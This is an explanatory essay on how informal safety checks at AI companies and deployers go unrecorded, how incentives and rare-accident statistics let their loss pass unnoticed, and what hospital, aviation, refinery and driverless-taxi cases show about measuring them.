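# Informal safety checks in AI companies: how they are lost unnoticed and how the loss could be measured

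## What informal safety checks are and why dashboards miss them

An informal safety check is something people do at work that catches errors, although no rule requires it and no record includes it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such checks alongside their official tests and approvals, as do deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work or services. Most of the checks are small. Suppose an engineer at an insurer has rewritten the instructions for a chatbot that answers questions about claims. The new version does better than the old one on the insurer's test conversations. Before releasing it, the engineer asks a colleague at the next desk whether the improvement looks a bit too large. The colleague remembers that the test conversations contain hardly any angry or confused customers. The engineer withdraws the change, and nobody records the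 conversation.

No record shows that anyone prevented a problem. The release log has one fewer entry than it would have had, the test score is still good, and there is no incident to report. The new instructions might also have worked perfectly well with angry customers, in which case there was no problem to prevent. Checks like this leave so little evidence that they are easy to lose and their value is hard to judge.

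### Four kinds of check

Informal safety checks include hesitating before acting, doubting a favourable result, asking a colleague, and passing on something one has noticed. They can overlap (the engineer hesitated because of a doubt, and then asked), but each applies to something different.

People hesitate in response to cues such as an unfamiliar command, a late hour, or a step that nobody can undo. The pause does not catch errors by itself, but it gives people time for a second look, which might.

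To doubt a favourable result, a person needs a sense, from having seen many such results, of how they usually come out and how they go wrong. That sense can make them suspicious, often before they can justify it, and someone may then act on the suspicion by rerunning the test or looking more closely. Some of OpenAI's testers had this kind of suspicion about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company released and soon withdrew.

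A question to a colleague draws on whatever that person happens to know, and it leads to a second judgement or to someone else taking over. The best descriptions come from hospitals. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of the psychologist James Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, retells several from the researcher Jane Carthey's observations of a heart operation on newborn babies. In one case, a scan showed an arrangement of the coronary arteries that is very hard to repair and occurs in about one in a hundred of these babies. The surgeon had never repaired one successfully, and asked another consultant, who had a good record with such cases, to operate instead. The operation succeeded. Carthey commented that the first surgeon might or might not have managed it, so, as with the insurer, nobody can say for certain what the question prevented. Asking was also hard, because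 people in the profession expected a good consultant to cope with anything.

Passing on an observation succeeds when somebody who can act on it learns of it. During another operation that Carthey watched, the scrub nurse, who hands the surgeon the instruments, counted the swabs and found one missing. The surgeon ignored several warnings. After ten minutes the nurse refused to hand over any more instruments, and the surgeon had to look. The swab was beside the baby's heart, pressing on a coronary artery. Nobody had noticed the pressure because a heart-lung machine was doing the heart's work. The count was a formal check, since counting swabs is ordinary procedure in an operating theatre, but the nurse's refusal to go on was informal, and a record of the count alone would omit it.

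An informal check can also fail because the person who hears it doesn't understand it. Reason also describes the death of an 18-year-old in Nottingham in 2001, largely recovered from leukaemia, after two junior doctors injected the drug vincristine into the patient's spine. Vincristine should be injected into a vein; in the spine it causes nerve damage that is usually irreversible. On taking the syringe, one of the doctors asked "vincristine intrathecally?", meaning into the spine. This was the right question, but the supervising doctor, three days into the post, did not grasp what it implied. The question is on record because the death led to an external inquiry. If the supervisor had stopped to think, the two doctors would have put the syringe back, and quite possibly nobody would have written anything down. Accident reports are a good source on informal checks, but a lopsided one, because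 they mostly record the checks that failed.

### What the numbers pick up

A dashboard is the set of numbers managers regularly use to steer an organisation, whether or not it is displayed on a screen. At an AI laboratory or deployer, it usually includes benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test tasks), user ratings, the number of requests blocked by a safety filter, changes shipped, review times, and incidents. These numbers reflect parts of the four checks.

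| Check | What may leave a trace | What leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitating | A later release, or one change fewer among those shipped | The reason for the pause, and the error if there was one |
| Doubting a favourable result | A second benchmark run, if someone orders one | The suspicion; the first score stays as good as it was |
| Asking a colleague | Longer review time, if the question goes through the review software | A question across a desk, and a change withdrawn before any review |
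| Passing on what one noticed | An incident, if someone files a report | A remark in a corridor, and what the listener then did differently |

User ratings and counts of blocked requests capture almost none of the informal safety checks. Ratings come from people who already have the product, and filter counts cover only what the software stopped, so neither includes an engineer's decision not to release something. When informal checks do affect the metrics, they tend to make a team look worse, since they show up as fewer changes, longer reviews and more incidents. A manager with no other information could reasonably conclude that a team with many informal checks is slow and has a lot of problems.

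This matters more when people rely heavily on the numbers. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers treat benchmark performance as evidence of safety, and take each deployment without an incident as confirmation that the model is safe and the tests it passed are reliable. They worry more about drift, in which everyday practice gradually becomes less safe. They argue by analogy from the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, and acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

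### Why safe work is hard to see

Accident researchers studied this problem long before AI companies faced it. In the best-known description of it, the organisational theorist Karl Weick (1987) called reliability "a dynamic non-event" in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, which drew on air traffic control and NASA. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, explains that reliability is dynamic because people preserve safety by making timely adjustments, and a non-event because successful outcomes rarely draw attention. From outside the control room, an afternoon when a controller moves two aircraft apart early looks the same as one when the aircraft were never going to meet.

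Weick was one of the researchers who studied high reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with fewer accidents than expected. Their cases were US Navy nuclear aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres. In later work, which *The Human Contribution* summarises, Weick and two co-authors argued that such organisations stay consistently alert but let their actions vary. Conventional "efficient" organisations instead fix the routine, while people's understanding of what is going on varies. Reason concludes that managers who stamp out variation in the name of safety may also remove the adjustments that were keeping the place safe.

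*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes the framework for, among other things, confusing reliability with safety. A filter that always blocks every phrase on its list is perfectly reliable, but it is unsafe if the list is badly drawn up. Reliability in this narrow sense is fairly easy to measure. Informal checks are valuable partly because someone may notice that the list is wrong, which a reliability figure doesn't measure.

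Reason's own contribution is the model of layered defences commonly known as the Swiss cheese model. A hazardous system has many protective layers. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are procedures, and some depend on people such as pilots, anaesthetists and control room operators. Every layer has holes, which open, close and move, and harm normally follows only when holes in many layers briefly line up. Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips, mistakes and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, and they can lie dormant for years. Informal checks belong to the human layer and are probably its least documented part. A staffing plan that leaves nobody with time for a colleague's question would be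 a latent condition. It could stay in place for a long time before anything happened, because a hole in one layer seldom causes harm by itself.

Work also differs from descriptions of it. Procedures and process charts describe work as imagined, which is how planners suppose the job goes. Work as done is what staff actually do to get the right result with the equipment and interruptions they have that day. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care, that things go right because people adjust to conditions, and that safety management has paid little attention to this. If one operation in 10,000 fails, regulators require a detailed report on that failure and nothing on the 9,999 successes. They call the habit of counting and fixing failures Safety-I, and the study of how work usually succeeds Safety-II.

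The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the contrast is false. In *Safety III* (2020), she replies that Hollnagel's Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers do now or have done for at least 70 years. If she is right, the white paper is unfair to the profession. But a procedure is still a poor record of what people did, and this narrower point is the one that matters for informal checks.

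Weick's followers speak of safety as a non-event, while resilience engineering, the tradition that grew up around Hollnagel's work, prefers to think of it as a dynamic event. In *HRO and RE*, Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) take this disagreement seriously because it affects how researchers study safe operations. It also affects measurement, because an observer cannot count accidents that did not happen but can stand in the room and count the adjustments people make, as Carthey did in the operating theatre.

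### Lagging and leading indicators

In safety management, a lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as accidents or outages, while a leading indicator is meant to show the state of the protections before any harm occurs. The incident count on an AI company's dashboard is a lagging indicator. Hollnagel and colleagues point out that when safety is perfect, such an indicator has nothing to count, which makes it very hard to show that safety work achieved anything or to argue for its budget.

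The count can also fall for bad reasons. In the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop on managing AI risk, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a scheme that rewards people for being accident-free, which can encourage them not to report accidents. A low count may then mean either that little went wrong or that people stopped reporting it.

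Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, offer earlier warning. Reason argues that an organisation that does not study them cannot know the limits of safe operation until it has crossed them. But a reporting system would not have recognised the insurer's engineer's case as a near miss, because the change never got near a customer. Benchmarks would not help either. A good one may well be a leading indicator of how a model will behave, but it does not measure whether engineers have kept the habit of asking each other.

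### Invisible work

Sociologists studying ordinary jobs have described the same difficulty. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People always see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators they use depends on the context. The question across the desk is visible to the two people talking but not to a manager who knows the team through its release log.

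*A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998), the introduction to the journal issue that included Star and Strauss's article, lists several kinds of invisible work. One consists of informal processes that are in nobody's job description but that the workplace depends on, such as conversations, gossip and storytelling. Another is work that managers consider routine but that takes a good deal of judgement. Nardi's example is Michael Muller's study of telephone operators at the company US West. Managers there had preconceptions about the operators' work and did not see that the operators were helping callers work out what to ask for. Researchers who had analysed the job before Muller missed this too, and Muller complained that their methods gave no hint that anything was missing. A dashboard has the same defect, because it does not show a blank for a quantity that nobody collects.

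### Friction that protects nothing

Not every delay or chat is a hidden safeguard. At the same workshop, Banks described an organisation that replaced its ineffective pre-meetings with one person who gathered workers' views and used machine learning to find the gaps and common themes. Someone defending those meetings could have called them an informal check, and the idea of invisible work would not have been enough to disprove that.

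Informal practice can also contribute to accidents. The protocol at the Nottingham hospital required staff to package the patient's two drugs separately and give them on separate days. Someone packed them together because the patient often missed appointments and was unlikely to come twice. The supervising doctor took on a task outside their job because nobody else seemed available. Reason remarks that both people wanted to be helpful. Such adjustments to local conditions keep imperfect systems running on other days, but here they helped to weaken the hospital's safeguards. Barkett and colleagues interpret the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island similarly. In their account, the reactor's operators habitually dealt with odd readings informally, without reporting or analysing them, and these workarounds had become standard practice.

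So a claim that some habit is a safety check needs evidence that the habit catches problems, preferably ones that later layers would have missed. The insurer could get this evidence without much difficulty. Someone could test the chatbot with the withdrawn instructions on a few hundred angry customer messages, without exposing it to real customers. If it responds well, the pause delayed the change by a day and caught nothing that time. One case is little evidence, but after fifty the insurer would know roughly what share of the changes its engineers withdraw are faulty. It would still know nothing about the faulty changes that nobody paused over.

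## Why the loss of a check does not show in the numbers

Suppose the insurer's engineers gradually stop asking each other about suspicious results. Their managers see more changes shipped and no more accidents than before, and conclude that the team has improved. Two mechanisms can produce this picture, and either can operate without the other. The first is incentives, which help to explain why a check weakens. People have limited time and energy, and if a company rewards the work it can count, they may put less into the work it can't. The second is statistics, which helps to explain why nobody finds out. Serious accidents are so rare in a single organisation that the accident count may not move for years after a check has gone. The figures for the insurer are illustrative and come from no real company.

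### Rewarding the work that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. One of its examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing. In most earlier models, the worker had a single task and pay affected only how hard they tried. When workers have several tasks, pay also affects how they divide their attention.

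A simplified version with two tasks is enough to show how an informal check can shrink. Let e1 be an engineer's effort on shipping changes, which the insurer counts, and e2 the effort on doubting results and asking colleagues, which it doesn't. The engineer receives a reward b for each unit of e1. This could be a bonus, but praise or a better chance of promotion would have the same effect. Nobody pays for e2, but the engineer cares about it anyway, and m is the strength of this intrinsic motivation per unit of checking. Effort also has a personal cost:

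cost = ½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2

The squared terms make each further unit of effort harder than the one before. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete. If k is 0, shipping doesn't make it any harder for the engineer to check. If k is close to 1, effort spent on shipping makes further checking harder by almost as much as the same effort spent on checking would.

The engineer chooses e1 and e2 to make b·e1 + m·e2, minus the cost, as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either effort brings in exactly what it costs:

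b = e1 + k·e2

m = e2 + k·e1

The second equation gives e2 = m − k·e1. Putting that into the first and rearranging gives:

e1 = (b − km)/(1 − k²)

e2 = (m − kb)/(1 − k²)

Since b has a minus sign in the formula for e2, a higher reward for shipping means less checking, although the engineer values checking as much as before. With k = 0.5 and m = 1, the results are:

| Reward for shipping (b) | Shipping effort (e1) | Checking effort (e2) |
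|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Doubling the reward triples the work that the insurer counts and ends the checking. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 2, so a manager would be wrong to call the engineer lazy. The extra changes may also be good ones. This result does not depend on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

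The insurer could do better if it took the checks into account. Suppose a unit of shipping and a unit of checking are each worth 2 to the insurer, and k is 0.5. In this simple case, the best reward under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is the value of the shipping minus k times the value of the checking, or 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the insurer left checking out of the calculation, it would set the reward at 2, the full value of the shipping, and get no checking at all.

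Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model adds random measurement error, which makes performance pay risky for the worker, but they also prove a result that doesn't depend on risk. They consider a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the burden on the contractor depends only on total effort, so the tasks compete fully for effort, and that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. The best contract is then a fixed payment with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into meeting the deadline. A fixed payment works only because people in the model willingly do some work without an incentive. Intrinsic motivation plays the same role for the insurer's engineer.

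An employer can also change the jobs themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer does best to give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak ones. They admit that this exaggerates an employer's freedom, since quality can't always be separated from output. The insurer could hire someone to review test results, but it would have more trouble reassigning the engineer's pause before a release, because that happens during the shipping work.

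### When rewards do not crowd out checking

The result reverses if the tasks help each other, which makes k negative. With k = −0.5 and the same m, raising b from 1 to 2 increases checking from 2 to 2.67. This could happen if talking a change over with a colleague made the next one easier to write. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, incentives depend on whether doing one task makes the other easier or harder for the worker. Whether the tasks make each other more valuable to the employer does not have the same effect. Engineers may therefore skip checks to ship more, even if checks make every shipped change more valuable to the insurer.

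Strong professional norms also help, though perhaps less than hoped. In the simple model, stronger norms mean a larger m, and checking stops only when the reward b reaches m/k. Doubling m to 2 therefore raises that stopping point from 2 to 4. Checking starts at a higher level, but until it stops, each increase in b still reduces it by as much as before. A norm gives full protection only if people treat it as a fixed minimum that no reward can shift, like the scrub nurse who refused to hand over more instruments. The model also holds m constant. If engineers follow their colleagues' example, m may fall as fewer of them ask questions, and checking would then decline faster than the formula predicts.

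Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from how companies pay people. In Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronics companies, difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted that a company would use its own sales staff instead of independent agents. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive at all. Both patterns fit the model, since weak incentives go with work that is hard to measure. Neither measures k for an engineer at an AI company. k is probably positive where checking and shipping compete for the same working hours, but this is a guess and could be wrong for some workplaces.

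### A clean record with and without the check

Now suppose the check has gone, for whatever reason. The insurer makes 0.5 serious errors a year, or one every two years. While it worked, the informal check caught 80% of them. A later layer, such as an automated release test, catches 90% of the errors that reach it. Accidents a year are then:

with the check: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

without the check: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

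Accidents have become five times as frequent, but they still happen only once every twenty years, up from once a century. If they happen independently at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt).

| | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents a year | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Chance of three years without an accident | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Years needed for a 95% chance of at least one accident | about 300 | about 60 |

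Three clean years are likely whether the check is working (97%) or gone (86%), so they are only weak evidence that it is working. A manager who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after three clean years, put the chance that the check is working at 0.97/(0.97 + 0.86), or 53%. Reaching 95% would take about 74 clean years. At least one accident in the three years would be stronger evidence, putting the chance that the check is gone at about 82%, but the insurer would get that evidence only after an accident had happened.

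In principle, the loss could be detected earlier, because errors that the informal check used to stop now reach the release test. The test's catches rise from about one every eleven years to about one every two. But someone would have to count catches over a long period to see the rise, and a manager could easily read the extra catches as proof that the release test is doing well.

### The rule of three

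If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper limit on its probability per trial, at 95% confidence, is approximately 3/n. An event with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of never occurring in n trials. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is approximately −3.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was booming and some surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper takes the formula, which it recommends for n above 30, from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* By this rule, a surgeon with 50 trouble-free operations can rule out only a complication rate above 6%.

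As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe.

The rule of three also applies to time. After three years without an accident, the insurer can rule out only rates above one accident a year, which is 20 times the rate without the check and 100 times the rate with it. Counting releases instead of years doesn't help. If the insurer makes 50 releases a year, three years without an accident give an upper limit of 2% per release, but even without the check only 0.1% of releases cause an accident.

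A statistician might object that the insurer knows more than its accident count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this argument about the rule of three, saying that prior knowledge is especially valuable when nothing has happened yet and that a deliberately cautious upper limit may backfire if used in a later decision. An insurer would make that mistake if it set aside money for an accident every year.

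Zhao and colleagues also want to use prior knowledge but worry more about its source. With few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions, and an analyst who picks a complete set of them for mathematical convenience may include some that nobody can justify. They therefore ask only for partial beliefs that an assessor can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and calculate the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs. This seems safer for a company that may have lost a check without noticing. Under either approach, though, the insurer would need evidence about the check other than the absence of accidents, for instance from planting harmless faults and counting how many of them are caught.

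### The saving shows within weeks

The benefit of dropping the check becomes visible much sooner than the harm. Suppose the team ships 20 changes a week, each taking three days on average from writing to release, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of a day and a half. When people stop asking colleagues questions, the average falls by half a day. After four weeks, a manager can compare 80 changes with the 80 before them. The difference between two such averages typically varies by about a quarter of a day by chance, so the half-day improvement already stands out. The team would have to wait 60 years, nearly 800 times as long, for a comparable chance of seeing even one accident.

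The insurer may still have been right to drop the check. If each question takes two people 15 minutes, the check takes ten hours a week, or about 500 hours a year. It prevents 0.04 accidents a year. Leaving aside the delay to releases, the check is worth keeping only if preventing one accident is worth more than 12,500 hours of work, which is about seven years of one person's time. Dropping it would be sensible for a chatbot that gives a few customers the wrong opening hours, but probably a mistake for one that wrongly tells thousands of people that they have no claim. Managers can't easily make this comparison, because they see the 500 hours but nothing on the dashboard shows the 0.04 accidents prevented.

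### Layers that miss the same errors

The example assumes that the release test catches 90% of the errors that reach it. The insurer could have learned that figure only while the informal check was working, and so only for errors that the engineers had missed. The 0.4 errors a year that the engineers used to stop did not reach the test then, so it may catch more or less than 90% of them.

If the test catches all of them, accidents stay at 0.01 a year and the informal check was redundant. If it misses all of them, accidents rise to 0.41 a year. The second case is plausible. If the release test uses the same stored conversations as the engineer's first test, a fault that appears only with angry customers will pass both tests.

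A loss that severe would be easier to discover, since 0.41 accidents a year gives a 95% chance of at least one within about seven years. But the chance of three years without an accident would still be 29%. Zhao and colleagues point out a related problem in autonomous vehicles, where a change to the machine-learning component also changes the set of failures that the separate safety system has to handle. A constant accident rate in the past is therefore not enough to justify modelling the rate as constant.

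### Rates that do not stay constant

Checks also tend to fade gradually, whereas the check in the example disappears overnight. If the informal check's catch rate falls steadily from 80% to zero over three years, the accident rate averages 0.03 a year and the chance of having no accidents in that time is 0.91. That is even harder to distinguish from the 0.97 chance for a team whose check is intact. The number of errors may also change during those years, because the company ships more or uses a new model that fails in unfamiliar ways.

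After a change like this, the old record loses much of its value as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates the loss in a numerical example. An autonomous vehicle has driven in a city through autumn and winter and continues, unaltered, into spring and summer. An assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. Under these assumptions, 1,000 driving scenarios without a failure before the change provide only as much evidence as about 120 after it. Other assumptions would give a different ratio, and the paper leaves changes to the vehicle's own software to future work.

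The 90% figure is harder to justify for informal checks. Weather statistics and traffic counts can support a belief that summer driving is no harder. A manager who hasn't noticed that engineers stopped asking questions will also believe that conditions are no worse, but without comparable evidence. The manager will still credit the team with a safety record it earned when engineers were asking questions.

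### When an AI system has millions of uses

The insurer's accidents are rare partly because it is one company with 50 releases a year. A large AI deployer may see more conversations in a morning than the insurer does in a year, so it can discover some kinds of harm very quickly. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and the loss of a check raises the rate of minor mistakes from one to two in 10,000. Daily mistakes would rise from 100 to 200, while chance normally moves the count by only about ten, so anyone counting them would notice within a day.

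Now suppose the same loss raises the rate of a severe harm from one in a billion conversations to five in a billion. By the rule of three, a deployer needs 600 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. That takes about 20 months at one million conversations a day and two months at ten million. In both cases, an average of three severe cases will have occurred by then, so higher volume brings the evidence sooner but doesn't reduce the harm done before it arrives.

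Data from driverless taxis show that a safety difference is easier to detect in common accidents than in rare ones. Waymo (2026) reported that over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, its driverless taxis had 86% fewer crashes involving injuries than human drivers would have had, a statistically significant difference. A typical driver would average about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Waymo's taxis had none, but a driver no safer than the typical one would also have none about 30% of the time.

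Waymo's figures to the end of June 2026 cover 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, again with no crash causing serious or fatal injuries. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over that distance, and a driver no safer than they are would have none by chance only about once in 20,000 times. A clean record can therefore be strong evidence when several accidents would otherwise have been likely, but the insurer would expect only 0.15 accidents in three years even without its check.

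Small samples can also mislead in the other direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. But in Austin, where the sample was relatively small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

Deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For injuries, a few million miles without one would be enough. A decade later, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company could report large and significant reductions in serious crashes, but its cars had still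 not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

Counts of frequent minor harms don't reliably show how often rare severe ones occur. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries partly for this reason. If it counted only the injuries, a technology that caused deaths but few serious injuries would look much safer than it is. An AI deployer could similarly reduce everyday mistakes while losing the one engineer who worried about the unusual, dangerous ones.

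Waymo also combines its software releases when it calculates crash rates, because splitting the miles among them would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but for rare crashes it could hide a release that was worse than the others. A weakened check would matter most at the level of individual releases.

A million conversations with one version of a chatbot test that version a million times, but they test the process that approved it only once. If engineers have stopped questioning good results, a fault may enter with the next version and affect all its users at once. The conversations are also not fully independent tests of the version, because many users ask similar things.

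Doubts about whether tests are independent can greatly change how much confidence their results justify. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes that the tests are independent with one who doesn't. As failure-free tests accumulate, the first approaches certainty that the software is reliable enough. The second, who always takes the worst case that their beliefs allow, gains confidence at first but eventually loses almost all of it, because a very long run without failures might mean that the tests keep repeating one another.

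Developers can sometimes forecast a model's own rare harmful behaviour before it happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A query that gets a harmless answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They estimate this chance for each test query, fit a line to the ten highest results on a suitable scale, and extend it to predict how high the chance is likely to be for the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar success with 7,725 queries, made by rewording 309 originals. Estimates from a random 30%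 of the queries reliably approximated the risks in the rest.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test result of zero. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use, and their second experiment drew both sets of queries from the same collection. A forecast based on the insurer's test conversations would still have left out the angry customers, however many conversations it covered.

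## How organisations lose checks without deciding to

The insurer's engineers stopped asking each other questions without being told to. Real organisations have also lost protections without deciding to, in several ways. People adapt gradually to pressure, managers rely on a number that doesn't measure the protection, a computer takes over only the part of a job that someone had written down, or staff no longer have time for the checks. The best-documented cases involve formal protections as well as informal ones, because investigators can reconstruct only what left a trace.

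### Drift towards an unseen boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) starts from the observation that people hardly ever follow instructions to the letter. Civil servants can go on strike by following theirs exactly. The writer of an instruction usually has one task in mind, but the worker has several under way and must choose how to fit them together. Rasmussen's model describes what guides those choices.

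Rasmussen's model treats everyday work as movement within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically, and beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept. Beyond the third, the work no longer functions acceptably, and a mistake that nobody can undo may lead to an accident. Inside the boundaries, people keep adapting how they work to the day's conditions, and Rasmussen compares this variation to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

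Random variation alone would take the work in no particular direction. But managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from the economic boundary, and people look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures push the work towards the third boundary, so it is likely to move there over time, although nobody is aiming for it.

An informal check is vulnerable to both pressures because it takes company time and effort from the engineer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also predicts less checking, but in that model the engineer keeps checking at the same level until the reward changes. In Rasmussen's model, checking can continue to decline under steady pressure, because people go on trying variations and tend to keep those that save time.

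People could stop short of the third boundary if they could see it. Layered defences make it hard to see, because weakening one layer has no immediate visible effect while the others hold. How far one person can safely go also depends on which checks other people have already relaxed. At the insurer, losing the informal check alone raises accidents from 0.01 to 0.05 a year, and losing the release test alone raises them to 0.1. Losing both raises them to 0.5. The engineers might reasonably skip a question because the test is there, while the people running the test approve a change because they assume the engineers have discussed it.

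Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people dealt with the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, the passenger numbers and the timetable, each trying to be cost-effective, and none could easily see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen concludes that if the act that set off such an accident had been prevented, another would probably have set it off later.

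In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the American officer and organisational researcher Scott Snook describes a related process in a military accident. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. Part of Snook's explanation is "practical drift", in which what people do slowly moves away from the written procedure. According to the summary in Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, people develop workarounds when they find that they can't follow every rule and still do the job, because the rules are general and fixed while their tasks are local and changing.

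An auditor can look for practical drift by comparing the manual with what people do. At the insurer, this audit would find nothing wrong, because the manual never told engineers to ask a colleague. Asking was itself a useful, unwritten local practice. Rasmussen's model fits informal checks better because it is based on distance from an accident rather than from a rule, but that distance is much harder to measure.

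Rasmussen doubts two common remedies. If a company widens the safety margin, people are likely to adapt and use up the extra margin. Safety campaigns counteract the pressures of cost and workload, but only for as long as they continue. Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

### The problem of hindsight

Organisations change their practices all the time, and most changes are harmless or improvements. Once we know that a ferry capsized, though, every earlier shortcut looks like a step towards the accident. Rasmussen's evidence for migration includes court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Investigators might find similar shortcuts in a company where nothing ever went wrong, if they examined one.

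Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full record of drift exists only after the failure it is supposed to predict, and that a company that is loosening its rules can look like one that is learning. As a partial test, they suggest examining how a developer's published safety policies change over time. Revisions should follow new safety information if the developer is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is coming to accept greater risk.

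Another reply is to look at what people wrote before the accident. This can show whether the decline was visible to anyone at the time, though not how often similar warnings are not followed by an accident. The written record from one oil refinery is unusually full.

### Texas City and the injury rate

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a stack, and the vapour ignited. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its final report in 2007.

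BP managed safety at the refinery mainly by tracking the rate of personal injuries, which mostly come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Preventing leaks, fires and explosions, known as process safety, is a separate task. In July 2004, managers told a visiting chief executive from BP's refining business that the refinery had its "best ever" recordable injury rate. But leaks and spills from equipment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The injury rate also counted a death the same as an injury, so three deaths in 2004 barely affected it.

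The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chair, James Baker, examined all five of BP's US refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence". According to the CSB, a BP vice president said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved.

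BP tracked the leaks, but nobody used that data to manage the refinery. It also tracked the share of process safety tasks that staff completed, such as fixing faults found in audits, and this figure counted towards bonuses until 2003. Completion fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the bonus formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts a fall of this kind, although budget cuts and repeated reorganisations at the refinery could also have contributed.

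Outside inspectors relied on a similar number. The CSB found that the US workplace safety regulator concentrated on sites with high injury rates, which left it less attention for rare catastrophes. So a low rate could make both the company and the regulator less likely to investigate.

The written warnings before the explosion were blunt. In November 2004, managers showed supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work". A safety culture survey in January 2005 reported exceptional fear of a catastrophe among staff. In February, the health and safety manager wrote of being "on the verge of something bigger happening". The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months.

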